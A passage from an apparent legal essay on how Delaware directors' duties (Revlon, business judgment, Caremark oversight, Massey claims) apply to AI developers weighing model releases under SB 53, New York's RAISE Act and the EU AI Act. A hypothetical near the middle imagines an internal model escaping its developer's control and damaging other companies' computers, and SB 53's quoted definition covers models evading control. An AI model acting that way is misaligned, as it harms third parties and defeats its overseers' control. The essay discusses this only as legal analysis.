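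The other limit comes from the sale of the cosmetics company Revlon in 1985. Pantry Pride, a hostile bidder, raised its bids from a low of $42 a share to $58. Revlon's directors preferred Forstmann Little, an investment firm that offered $57.25, and tried to end the contest by giving Forstmann an option to buy two divisions for at least $100 million less than Revlon's own bankers thought they were worth. The directors favored Forstmann partly because it promised to support the price of notes Revlon had issued. The notes had lost about an eighth of their value, and their holders were threatening to sue.

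In *Revlon, Inc. v. MacAndrews & Forbes Holdings* (Moore, 1986), the Delaware Supreme Court held that the directors had breached their duties. A board may consider other groups if there are "rationally related benefits accruing to the stockholders". Once the company is for sale, the board loses that latitude and must get stockholders the best price. According to *Revlon in Review*, a note for boards by the law firm Pillsbury, this duty also arises when a break-up becomes inevitable or a transaction will change who controls the company.

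Suppose two companies make cash offers for Northgate. One has a poor safety record and offers $50 a share, while the other is careful and offers $48. If both offers are equally certain to go through, Northgate's board must take the $50. A year earlier, the board could lawfully have spent that $2 a share on safety.

Suppose Twitter's directors had thought Elon Musk was the wrong person to police public debate when he offered to buy the company. According to Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor who discussed the purchase with ABC News, Musk's offer so far exceeded what the directors' advisers said the company was worth that refusing it would have breached their duties. That may be slightly too strong, since *Revlon* does not force a company to put itself up for sale, and Delaware courts have let boards use poison pills against bids the boards consider too low. But directors would struggle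 to argue that a price is too low when their own advisers call it generous, and distrust of the buyer's effect on public debate would not justify refusing instead. The directors of a public benefit corporation would have more room to refuse.

### A finished model that stays in the lab

AI developers now face a version of this choice. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have models far more powerful than any they have released, and have struggled to make them safe enough for the public. The report draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. Staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some think the companies should stop training new ones.

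Two decisions in August 2026 show how much discretion boards have. OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic said the same month that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Business judgment review could protect both decisions. A board can also delay only part of a release. By September, OpenAI planned to release Astra broadly but limit its strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

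Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, so their directors have a stronger legal basis for caution than most. Caution is harder to justify at an ordinary corporation. Suppose one such company, Northgate, is worth $500 million and has finished a powerful new model. Releasing it would bring in $40 million of profit, but a serious accident would destroy the company. The expected loss equals the profit if the chance of an accident is 8%, because 8% of $500 million is $40 million. The safety team's estimates range from 2% to 15%. If the directors settle on 10%, the expected loss is $50 million, so holding the model back is better for stockholders, and no judge would redo the directors' estimate.

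Now suppose that everyone at Northgate agrees the chance of an accident is 2%, and that an accident would also do $10 billion of damage to the public. The expected loss is $200 million for the public and $10 million for the company. On those figures alone, stockholders would be better off with a release. The board could still lawfully hold the model back if it believed, for example, that a release would make customers trust the company less or make its best researchers leave. Its legal position would be much weaker if it conceded that holding the model back would hurt stockholders even in the long run, and gave public safety as its only reason.

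What the directors say therefore matters. They can safely say "We are delaying this model because an accident could ruin us", and they can safely admit that the delay will hurt this year's profit. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company may slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and an ordinary corporation could say the same about short-term costs. Its directors should avoid announcing that they have stopped trying to benefit stockholders at all. The reasons they give must also be their real ones, since evidence that a board invented its reasons afterward would help a plaintiff prove bad faith.

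A stockholder who sued over the delay would have to overcome the presumption of the business judgment rule. Self-interest would be hard to prove against directors who own Northgate stock and are giving up profit along with the other stockholders. The exculpation clause would usually bar damages for carelessness alone. Like Shlensky, the plaintiff would also have to show that the company had lost money overall, meaning that the profits from a release would have exceeded the cost of whatever went wrong.

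The same presumption would protect Northgate's directors if they released the model instead. The safety team's memo would be damaging in the press, but it could help the directors in court by showing that they had heard the case against release before voting. The law leaves the choice to the board, with two exceptions. The presumption would not cover a release that the directors knew to be illegal, and a board that had arranged never to hear from the safety team would face a separate claim for failure of oversight.

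A company that withholds a model from customers may still use it internally. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) described an unreleased Anthropic model that staff used heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. Internal use makes withholding a model easier to justify to stockholders, since the company still gets something for its money, but it also means that withholding protects the public less. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

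### Why the permission may go unused

Corporate decision-makers often have a personal reason to favor growth. McRitchie's complaint alleged that Meta's large stock grants to its executives gave them an incentive to raise the company's value at society's expense. According to Laster, Sheryl Sandberg, Meta's former chief operating officer, had made about three-quarters of her wealth by selling Meta shares. Such holdings align managers' interests with those of stockholders, but not with those of people outside the company. Employees who spoke to Mills feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

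Directors also need stockholders' votes to keep their seats. Strine (2015), in *The Dangers of Denial*, argued that Delaware law gives only stockholders power over the board, and that people who ignore this misjudge how directors will behave. Gordon's check, the stockholder vote, can favor caution if large diversified funds ask for it, but it can equally favor speed. At a company with a controlling founder, the other stockholders' votes may not matter.

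Competition weakens the case for restraint, because a developer that holds back may lose business without making anyone safer. Early in 2026 the Defense Department cut its use of Claude after a dispute with Anthropic over safety limits. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for the department's classified networks (Axios, *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, 2026). Marks, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, told Fortune (2026) that companies keep building partly because they fear "less responsible" competitors. Anthropic has also warned that, without global coordination, companies will have to make safety decisions under competitive and geopolitical pressure (The Next Web, *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks*, 2026). The Defense Department episode suggests that the pressure is real, although companies also have an interest in blaming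 their rivals.

Developers also need a great deal of money. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) reported that the company began trading at a value of about $1.5 trillion. Investors who pay that much expect years of rapid growth. A board may be within its rights to withhold its best model, but the company may then have to pay more for its next round of capital, while a competitor that released a similar model can raise the money to build a stronger one.

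## What the duty of oversight covers

The business judgment rule protects directors' decisions, so it covers a board that hears its safety team's warnings and then decides what to do, but not one that never asks for them. Delaware's duty of oversight applies to boards that never ask and to boards that receive warnings and knowingly do nothing. The argument set out earlier assumes that directors owe this duty only to the corporation and its stockholders. That may seem odd, because the best-known oversight cases involve harm to the public from contaminated ice cream and airliner crashes.

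### Two ways to breach the duty

*Caremark* (1996) concerned a health-care company that paid about $250 million after prosecutors accused it of rewarding doctors for referring patients. Chancellor William Allen, reviewing a settlement of the stockholders' suit, wrote that directors must try to set up a system for reporting bad news to them. The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this idea in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), after the bank AmSouth paid $50 million in fines and penalties for failing to report suspicious transactions. The stockholders lost because AmSouth had a reporting system and its directors had not known that it was failing.

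*Stone* set out the two ways directors can breach the duty, and *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026) restates them. Directors are liable if they "utterly failed to implement any reporting or information system or controls". They are also liable if they have such a system but consciously fail to monitor it, for example by ignoring a "red flag", a warning so clear that it calls for action.

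Both kinds of breach require bad faith, which means the directors knew they were not doing their job. Even gross carelessness is not enough. In a company with 100,000 employees, some will break the rules whatever the board does, and a test of carelessness would encourage courts to judge boards in hindsight, which the business judgment rule exists to prevent. Directors rarely write down that they have chosen to ignore a danger, so courts have to infer their state of mind. According to *Conceptualizing Caremark* (Shapira, 2025), judges look at how central the neglected risk was to the company, how closely past warnings matched the later disaster, and how clear the legal obligation was.

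Plaintiffs seldom win oversight suits. Allen called oversight liability "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for them. Before they can question anyone under oath, they usually have to show with specific facts that most of the board faces a substantial likelihood of liability. Since 2019 the courts have let more of these suits go forward, and by 2023 five of the ten largest derivative settlements on record came from oversight claims. But none of the recent successes that Shapira lists was won at trial.

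### Three deaths and a recall

In early 2015, Blue Bell Creameries, one of the largest ice cream makers in the United States, had an outbreak of listeria bacteria that killed three people. According to the Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the company recalled all its products, stopped production at every plant and laid off more than a third of its workforce. It then ran short of cash and had to take money from a private-equity investor, which diluted the existing stockholders.

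Jack Marchand, one of those stockholders, sued the directors on Blue Bell's behalf. His main allegations, as summarized in Midpage's *Marchand II v. Barnhill*, were that the board had no committee for food safety and no procedure for receiving regular reports on it, and that its minutes recorded no discussion of repeated positive tests for listeria. The directors replied that Blue Bell had sanitation manuals, outside audits and a record of complying with federal and state rules. The Court of Chancery dismissed the suit, reasoning that Marchand was really complaining about how well the monitoring worked.

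The Supreme Court reversed. It said that nominal compliance with the Food and Drug Administration's rules did not show that the *board* was monitoring food safety (Spivey, Phillips and Pryor, *The Blue Bell ice cream listeria outbreak and its fallout*, 2019). Its central holding was that a court may infer bad faith if a board makes no effort to stay informed about "a compliance issue intrinsically critical to the company's business operation" (quoted in Jones Day, *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects*, 2019). Lawyers now call such issues "mission critical".

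The losses at stake in the *Marchand* suit were Blue Bell's, which counts against reading the ruling as a duty to look after the people who eat the company's ice cream. The deaths mattered to the claim because they showed how important food safety was to the business and because the outbreak led to the recall. If inspectors had found the listeria before anyone ate the ice cream, the recall and the shutdown might have cost almost as much, and Marchand could have brought almost the same claim. The families of the dead, like Ana in the earlier example, had no share in his claim and would have had to sue the company themselves.

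### Who received the Boeing money

Crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, near Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. Quimbee's *In re Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* attributes the crashes to a software problem and an engineering defect that Boeing had not disclosed, and puts the company's costs at about $22.5 billion by 2020. Boeing's stockholders sued the directors over the damage to the company.

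In *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Delaware Court of Chancery, 2021), Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn let most of the suit proceed. The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021) explains that the stockholders had adequately alleged both kinds of breach: that the board had no means of overseeing safety before the first crash, and that it ignored warnings between the first crash and the second. The stockholders had obtained 630,000 pages of internal documents, which helped them describe what the board did and did not discuss. The board's minutes mentioned safety only in passing, often in connection with pleasing the regulator. The directors treated the first crash mostly as a public-relations problem.

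The two sides settled the derivative suit in November 2021 for $237.5 million, about 1% of the $22.5 billion, and all of it went to Boeing. The families had to seek compensation through their own claims against the company and through the criminal case. In January 2021 Boeing had agreed with the Justice Department to pay a penalty of $243.6 million and more than $2 billion in compensation to airlines and families. Another agreement, in May 2025, required it to pay a further $444.5 million to the families and other beneficiaries of the victims. For the company, compensating victims is one of the losses that an accident causes, and a later section covers how large that loss can become.

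Passengers did gain something from the stockholders' settlement, because Boeing also agreed to change how its board worked. It created a committee of independent directors to oversee aircraft safety, promised to have at least three directors with relevant expertise, and split the jobs of chief executive and board chair.

Soon after these reforms, in January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX at 15,000 feet. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed four bolts to repair rivets and not put the bolts back. Eight people suffered minor injuries. Stockholders sued again. Zurn, who had since joined the state's Supreme Court but heard this case in the lower court, dismissed the oversight claims on August 13, 2026.

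This time the board had discussed airplane safety at every meeting, and the new committee had met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. The plaintiffs filled 95 pages with reports the directors had received, and argued that nearly all of these reports were red flags. Zurn feared that this argument would turn thorough reporting into evidence of disloyalty. Many of the reports concerned ordinary manufacturing trouble. Others described problems that management was already working on, or that had nothing to do with the missing bolts. Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley, whose law firm represented the defendants, stress the deference the ruling gives directors.

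The contrast between the two Boeing cases suggests how much the duty of oversight can do for outsiders. The duty gave Boeing's directors a strong reason to pay attention to safety, but a board can fulfill it while the company's products are still dangerous. It did not ensure that every plane left the factory with its bolts in place, and after the blowout federal auditors alleged 97 instances of noncompliance.

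In Shapira's view, the outcome of an oversight claim depends much less on whether people died than on whether the board's efforts to oversee the risk were genuine or only for show. Some commentators have suggested that judges are stricter when people die, but Shapira finds that other decisions don't fit this explanation. The Court of Chancery let a claim about faulty financial reporting proceed, although nobody's life was at risk, and dismissed one about the safety of gas pipelines, which can kill.

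### Risks that break no law

Blue Bell and Boeing both operated under detailed safety rules, so their boards had legal compliance to monitor. Courts have been far less willing to apply the duty of oversight when a company takes a risk that no law forbids.

In the *Citigroup* litigation (2009), stockholders argued that the bank's directors had ignored signs of trouble in the subprime mortgage market before the financial crisis. Chancellor William Chandler dismissed the oversight claims because the warnings were about the economy and did not point to any wrongdoing inside the bank that the directors could have stopped. He also thought it almost impossible for a judge, looking back, to tell whether directors had evaluated a business risk properly.

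The SolarWinds case, *Bingle* (2022), is closer to the problems of AI. Hackers broke into SolarWinds, a software company, and used its product to reach its customers, including parts of the US government. The full board had not discussed cybersecurity in the 26 months before the attack. Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock accepted that cybersecurity was mission critical for such a company but still dismissed the suit. The board had assigned oversight of cybersecurity to a committee, which had met and heard a briefing but failed to pass its concerns on to the full board. No statute or regulation had required the company to do more, so how much to spend on keeping criminals out was a business decision.

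Glasscock observed that no Delaware case had imposed oversight liability solely for a failure to monitor business risk. He could imagine "an extreme hypothetical" in which directors' bad faith might lead to such liability, but didn't describe one. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the dismissal in 2023.

Whether a grave but lawful danger to outsiders can ever support a claim is an open question, and the 2026 Boeing opinion contains language for both answers. In one passage Zurn describes a red flag as a sign that a company is breaking the law "or otherwise headed for a corporate trauma", which could include a lawful disaster. But a footnote quotes an earlier ruling that the risks directors ignored "must be legal violations". The plaintiffs lost under either version, so the court did not have to choose. Most of the decisions lean toward requiring a legal violation.

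Even the wider version of the duty concerns trauma suffered by the corporation. Shapira thinks that some lawful risks could qualify, but only the rare ones that could do disastrous damage to a company's long-term reputation. Carbon emissions would usually fail this test because, although they are a major problem for society, they have little effect on most companies' reputations. Most directors therefore need not fear personal liability for failing to make emissions a top priority.

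### Four dangers at one developer

Suppose Northgate, the fictional company from earlier sections, now sells a single AI model and uses a more powerful one internally. Its board has never asked for a safety report on either.

First, suppose a statute requires developers to test models before release, and Northgate's managers skip the tests. The regulator finds out, fines the company and orders it to withdraw the model. The case law clearly covers this failure. For a company with one product, the testing rule is as central as food safety was for Blue Bell, and the board had no way of learning whether anyone was following it. If the directors had known about the violation and approved it, they would also be liable under *Massey*, a 2011 decision discussed in the next section.

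Suppose that no statute applies, but the model recommends wrong doses to the hospitals that use it. Patients are hurt, and hospitals sue Northgate and cancel their contracts. A stockholder would rely on *Marchand*, since the board had ignored the safety of the company's only product. The directors would answer that *Marchand* was about compliance and that Northgate had broken no regulation. The stockholder could reply that selling a defective product may be a tort, a wrong for which the victim can sue, even if no regulation forbids it. Shapira reads a 2023 ruling about Fox News as implying that directors may not adopt a business model that relies on committing a tort, in that case defamation. But that ruling only decided which lawyers would lead the case, and it concerned deliberate conduct. The stockholder's best argument is probably that the board ignored safety completely, whereas SolarWinds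 at least had a committee. A court might let the claim go forward, but no precedent requires it to.

Harm to strangers would be harder to bring within the duty. Suppose criminals use Northgate's lawfully released model to shut down a city's water supply. The residents lose $400 million, and Northgate loses $5 million in canceled contracts. This looks much like *Bingle*, because third parties committed the crime and no statute required the company to prevent it. The stockholder would have to argue that the directors knew such an attack could devastate Northgate and deliberately ignored the risk, which would be difficult when the company lost only $5 million. Even if the stockholder won completely, Northgate would ordinarily recover no more than that, and the residents would recover nothing.

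The internal model is the hardest case to classify. Suppose Northgate uses it to write code, which is lawful, and it escapes the company's control and damages other companies' computers. Before the escape, there would have been no release for a regulator to review and no customers to complain. A claim that the board should have monitored the danger would therefore be speculative, although the stockholder would have one advantage over the plaintiffs in *Bingle*. The model was Northgate's own, and Shapira notes that courts more readily attribute harm to directors when the problem arises inside the company.

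A second escape would be different if managers had told the board about the first. The directors would then have had a specific warning about the same problem, and Zurn required that kind of connection between a red flag and the later harm. If they did nothing, they would resemble Boeing's board after the first crash. The stockholder would still have to overcome the objection that using the model was lawful, unless the first escape had broken a law or exposed Northgate to claims.

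Northgate's own publicity might also have made the stockholder's task easier. In a 2023 case about sexual harassment at McDonald's, Vice Chancellor Laster did not need to infer that the problem was mission critical, because the company's statements had stressed the importance of a respectful workplace. An AI developer that advertises its commitment to safety, or warns investors of catastrophe as Anthropic's prospectus does, would struggle to call safety a side issue. But harassment is also illegal, and a company's statements do not make a lawful risk unlawful, even though they can prove that the risk is important to the company.

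Northgate's directors could avoid most of these claims with little effort by setting up a safety committee that meets every quarter, questions the safety team and keeps proper minutes. If they then decided in good faith that a lawful release was worth the danger to strangers, the business judgment rule would again protect them.

### Whether the duty should reach further

Shapira welcomes the growth of oversight suits, partly because they discourage companies from harming outsiders. Some who would leave such harm to regulators also argue that a company may treat a fine as the price of breaking a rule. Treating fines this way works only if they reflect the harm, and large companies can reduce the fines they expect, for example by hiding information from the regulator. Directors also have reasons to stay ignorant, since they often hold stock, so they benefit from the profits, and can later deny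 knowing how those profits were made. The threat of a suit gives them a reason to ask for written reports, which make bad news more likely to reach someone who can act on it.

There is some evidence that boards' lawyers have paid more attention to oversight duties since *Marchand*. A Harvard forum that republishes law firms' advice carried five items on these duties in the ten years before the case and 35 in the following four. These counts measure only advice, and showing that anyone is safer would require accident figures. Shapira's argument about fines also has a limit. It applies only to companies that break the law, so it doesn't support suits over dangers that legislatures have left unregulated.

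In *Against Corporate Oversight*, Ebrahim (2025) wants courts to rely less on the duty of oversight and return to the business judgment rule. Ebrahim doubts that one conception of risk suits every kind of danger. The paper focuses on cybersecurity, where Ebrahim argues that fear of liability makes directors overly cautious without making companies much safer. One proposal is to treat oversight as part of the duty of care. At most large companies, this would end damages claims against directors for poor oversight, because exculpation clauses cover breaches of the duty of care. But the worry about excessive caution and the general case for deference are both weaker when the public would bear most of the harm.

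Stephen Bainbridge, a law professor at UCLA, opposes extending the duty to environmental and social risks. He has long described the business judgment rule as a doctrine of abstention, under which courts should generally stay out of boards' decisions. In a 2008 article that Ebrahim cites, he and two co-authors complained that the duties of good faith and oversight needlessly complicated Delaware law. Extending the duty to lawful AI risks would raise the same difficulty as McRitchie's suit against Meta. To decide whether directors had neglected a danger to society, a judge would need some idea of how much danger a lawful business may create, and company law has no standard for that.

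A legislature can create a legal obligation where there was none. Shapira wrote in 2025 that biased AI systems were not yet a mission-critical risk for many companies, but predicted that they would probably become one within a couple of years. He also noted that risks are more likely to attract regulation as they become more important. If a new statute required Northgate to test its model for misuse against water systems, a board that never asked about the tests would be neglecting a legal obligation, even though the people in danger had no connection to the company.

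## How safety laws turn public harm into a board duty

When Laster dismissed McRitchie's suit against Meta, he reasoned in part that legislatures should deal with harm to outsiders. Once a legislature does, directors' duties change too. Directors still owe those duties to the corporation and its stockholders, but the duty of loyalty forbids knowingly breaking the law for profit. A law written to protect outsiders therefore binds the board through its duty to the company.

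### The Upper Big Branch mine

On April 5, 2010, an explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners, the most in any American mining accident in 40 years. An investigation for the state's governor found that the ventilation had let methane build up, that workers had spread too little crushed limestone to keep coal dust from igniting, and that water sprays on the machines did not work properly. About 79% of the 1,803 dust samples that federal officials took after the explosion failed to meet federal standards.

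Massey had a long record of violations. In 2008 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges over a fire that killed two miners. In 2009 federal inspectors issued it 10,653 citations and orders, more than in any earlier year. Its chief executive, Don Blankenship, had sent mine superintendents a memo in 2005 telling them to ignore any instruction except to "run coal", though he wrote days later that he had not meant to put profit before safety. An earlier stockholder suit had forced the board to set up a safety committee, but the board left Blankenship in charge as citations kept rising.

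Stockholders sued the directors and officers again after the explosion. Strine (2011), then a judge on the Court of Chancery, thought in *In re Massey Energy Company Derivative and Class Action Litigation* that their claims would probably survive a motion to dismiss. He reasoned that nobody can serve a Delaware corporation loyally by knowingly making it seek profit through illegal acts, because Delaware's corporation statute allows companies to be formed only for lawful business.

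An oversight claim concerns something the directors failed to do. Laster (2022) explains in *Lebanon County Employees' Retirement Fund v. Collis* that a "Massey claim" concerns something they did, such as adopting a business plan they knew to be illegal. The same events can support both claims. A board that does nothing after hearing of a violation has ignored a warning, which can support an oversight claim. If the board votes to continue the violation, it has chosen to break the law, which can support a Massey claim.

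Both claims depend on what the directors knew, and directors can still lobby against a rule they dislike or challenge a citation in court. Massey contested 34% of its alleged violations in 2009, compared with 27% across the industry, and contesting them was not in itself disloyal. But Strine warned that a company with a criminal record takes a large risk when it treats its regulators as conspirators, and that its directors can't rely on the mere appearance of an effort to comply.

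### Why a small fine is no excuse

Some scholars have argued that managers should break certain laws when doing so is profitable. Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel made the best-known version in a 1982 article on takeovers and antitrust law. They reasoned that the penalty for breaking a rule shows how much the legislature wants companies to sacrifice to obey it. Critics later called this idea "law as price".

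Suppose a delivery driver double-parks, which costs other motorists $50 in lost time and saves the delivery company $80. If the fine is $50, the company can pay it and still be $30 better off, and the fine covers the harm to everyone else. In Easterbrook and Fischel's view, a manager who insisted on obeying the parking rule would waste $30. They limited this argument to economic regulation and excluded laws against violence and other acts that are wrong in themselves, so they might not have applied it to a coal mine.

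To reflect the harm, a fine must also account for violations that go undetected. If inspectors catch one violation in ten, the fine for a $1 million harm would have to be $10 million. If a disaster would cost more than the company is worth, no fine could reflect the harm, because the company could not pay a fine that large.

Delaware law's objection is simpler and does not depend on the size of the fine. A company's legal powers extend only to lawful business, so its directors have no authority to choose to break a statute and pay the fine. Massey's stockholders alleged that federal regulators had assessed nearly $27 million in penalties against the company over about two years. Paying those penalties, which Massey could afford, would not have given it permission to leave a mine badly ventilated.

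The rule, taken literally, covers double-parking as well as mine safety, which seems harsh for a company with thousands of drivers. But a stockholder has little reason to sue over parking tickets, because the company loses little and it would be hard to show that the board approved the practice. The rule matters more when directors personally learn of a serious violation and approve it because the fine is low.

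### Opioids and the board of AmerisourceBergen

AmerisourceBergen, now called Cencora, is one of the three large companies that deliver prescription drugs to American pharmacies. Federal law required it to report suspicious opioid orders, such as unusually large ones, and not to ship them unless it had checked that the drugs would not reach the illegal market. Nearly 218,000 Americans died of overdoses involving prescription opioids between 1999 and 2017.

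Pension funds that owned stock in the company alleged that it had pursued small independent pharmacies, which paid higher prices, without spending much more on checking their orders. In 2015 the company adopted a new monitoring program, which the funds said was designed to reduce reports of suspicious orders. In 2018 it received about 26.5 million opioid orders and judged 489 of them suspicious. A Senate report found that a competitor, McKesson, had reported 75 times as many suspicious orders in Missouri on similar volumes.

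The directors knew that states, cities and prosecutors were pursuing the company. By early 2019 the board had received a report describing more than 1,600 federal cases. "The directors did not just see red flags; they were wrapped in them," Laster wrote. He thought the alleged facts could support both an oversight claim and a Massey claim, because one could infer that the directors had adopted the 2015 program to evade the law, then kept it until they could offer improvements as part of a settlement.

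Laster dismissed the suit anyway. A federal judge in West Virginia had found, after a two-month trial in a separate case, that the company complied with its duties, and Laster concluded that directors could not have knowingly approved a violation that never happened. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed him in December 2023. According to Hogan Lovells' *Lebanon County v. Collis*, the court held that he had in effect adopted another court's factual findings, which a judge should not do so early in a case.

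The reversal revived the suit, but Laster's reasoning still shows that a Massey claim depends heavily on a clear legal obligation. The claim fails if a court later finds that the company broke no law, no matter how many people have died. Directors can also argue that they believed the company was complying if the law was uncertain when they acted.

### The company's loss still sets the damages

Strine wrote that mine safety laws are meant to protect miners, "not to protect Massey and its stockholders". The stockholders could sue only over Massey's losses from the disaster, which their expert estimated at $900 million to $1.4 billion. Strine thought their claims were worth much less. The stockholders would have to prove what each director knew, even the wealthy directors might be unable to pay that much, and insurance might not cover deliberate wrongdoing. Winning could also hurt Massey, because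 proof that its leaders had caused widespread violations might expose it to larger fines and punitive damages.

Strine made these points while refusing to block Massey's sale to a competitor, Alpha Natural Resources. The sale closed, and the Court of Chancery dismissed the derivative claims in 2017 because the former Massey stockholders had lost the right to bring them (Potter Anderson's *In re Massey Energy Co. Derivative and Class Action Litig* (2017)). The court therefore never ruled on whether Massey's directors had been disloyal, even though Massey claims are named after this case. A federal jury did convict Blankenship in 2015 of conspiring to violate mine safety standards.

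AmerisourceBergen agreed in 2021 to pay states and local governments up to about $6.4 billion over 18 years. In 2025 its directors and officers agreed to settle the stockholders' opioid suit for $111.25 million, subject to the court's approval. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Notice of Pendency and Proposed Settlement of Stockholder Derivative Action* (2025) explains that the directors' insurers, rather than the directors themselves, would pay this sum, and that it would go to the company after lawyers' fees. The settlement was about 1.6% of the more than $7 billion that the funds said the company had lost. The directors denied wrongdoing.

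The loss the stockholders sued over was that large only because the law restricted opioid sales and governments could demand billions from the company over alleged violations.

### What the AI statutes require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. Its heaviest duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that covers, among other things, how they test for dangerous capabilities, when they use outside evaluators, how they protect unreleased models from theft and how they manage the risks of models they use only internally.

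SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act such as murder or theft. A fall in the value of shares, including the developer's own, does not count as property damage.

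The company must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and may not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It must also let employees who work on these risks report dangers anonymously, and pass their reports to its officers and directors at least once a quarter. This requirement to pass on reports may be the most useful provision for company law, because managers can't lawfully keep the reports from the board, and a director who has received one will find it hard to deny knowing about the danger.

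SB 53 requires a company to explain in a framework how it approaches the danger from its models, and then to do what it has promised. The law doesn't prohibit the release of a dangerous model, but the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the framework.

New York came closer to regulating the release itself. The version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as 100 deaths or serious injuries. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after she and the legislature agreed on amendments that removed the ban and brought the act close to California's. It now uses California's threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage.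 Large developers must publish a framework, follow it, and report incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. These companies must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data, with some exceptions for open-source models. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes if training used more than 10^25 operations. Developers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

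"Systemic risk" in the EU's AI Act is much broader than "catastrophic risk" in California. It covers significant effects on the EU market that arise from a model's reach or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, with no minimum number of deaths. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the market.

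Of the three laws, only the EU's requires a developer to reduce the danger regardless of what its own plan provides, but it doesn't specify how much danger may remain. A voluntary code of practice gives more detail on how to comply and calls for developers to assign someone to oversee systemic risk, such as a board committee. Montagnani and Passador (2026), in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0*, point out that the EU act doesn't regulate boards directly, but they expect it to encourage what they call "AI due care" among directors.

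A stockholder could prove disloyalty more easily when the breach of a safety law is clear. California's duty to follow a published plan may be modest, but a breach can be obvious, such as when the company does not run a test the plan called for. The duty to "mitigate" systemic risk is more ambitious, but two competent safety teams could disagree about whether a company has met it. A director who relied in good faith on the team that thought the company had complied would not have knowingly broken the law.

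Delaware courts have not yet applied the *Massey* rule to a breach of the AI Act. They are unlikely to ignore a law merely because it is foreign, since a 2004 ruling that Strine cites condemned bribery to obtain government permits for a telecommunications business in Brazil.

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so a board must still make its company obey these laws. If Congress overrode them or a court struck them down, directors would no longer have that duty. The company's framework would again be an ordinary promise unless federal law made it binding.

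### A board that hears of a broken promise

Suppose Northgate, the invented company, now has enough revenue and a large enough model to fall under SB 53. In its framework, Northgate promises that outside experts will spend six weeks testing whether each new model could help someone make a biological weapon, and that it will not release the model until they finish. A competitor is about to release a similar model, so Northgate's managers stop the tests after two weeks and schedule the release for Friday. On Monday, the head of safety tells the board.

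Releasing the model four weeks early would bring in an extra $40 million, and the fine would be at most $1 million if the attorney general treated the departure as one violation. The directors should release it under "law as price", but they may not do so under *Massey* because they know that the release would break the law. Neither the business judgment rule nor an exculpation clause would protect a vote to go ahead. The directors could not defend the vote by showing that they honestly expected the release to benefit stockholders.

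The board could wait four weeks or change the framework. SB 53 makes it harder to break a safety promise quietly, but it lets a developer revise its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The board might therefore shorten the tests to two weeks and then release the model. That might be lawful, provided the justification was honest and the company had not misled anyone about the risk. The vote would then be a business decision of the kind that courts rarely second-guess.

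If the board releases the model in breach of the plan and nothing goes wrong, Northgate might have to pay the $1 million fine and $2 million in legal costs. Even if a court refused to let the directors offset these losses with the illegal profit, a stockholder could recover only about $3 million for the company. If the model instead helped an attacker kill 60 people, the directors would have been equally disloyal, but Northgate's loss would depend on how much the victims' families could win from it and how many customers left.

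Suppose a competitor, Calder, promises in its framework only "such expert testing as the company considers appropriate", and releases an equally dangerous model after two weeks of tests. Calder has kept its promise, so a stockholder would struggle to find a violation that the directors knew about. Northgate's directors could face a claim of disloyalty for conduct that was lawful at Calder, only because Northgate had promised more.

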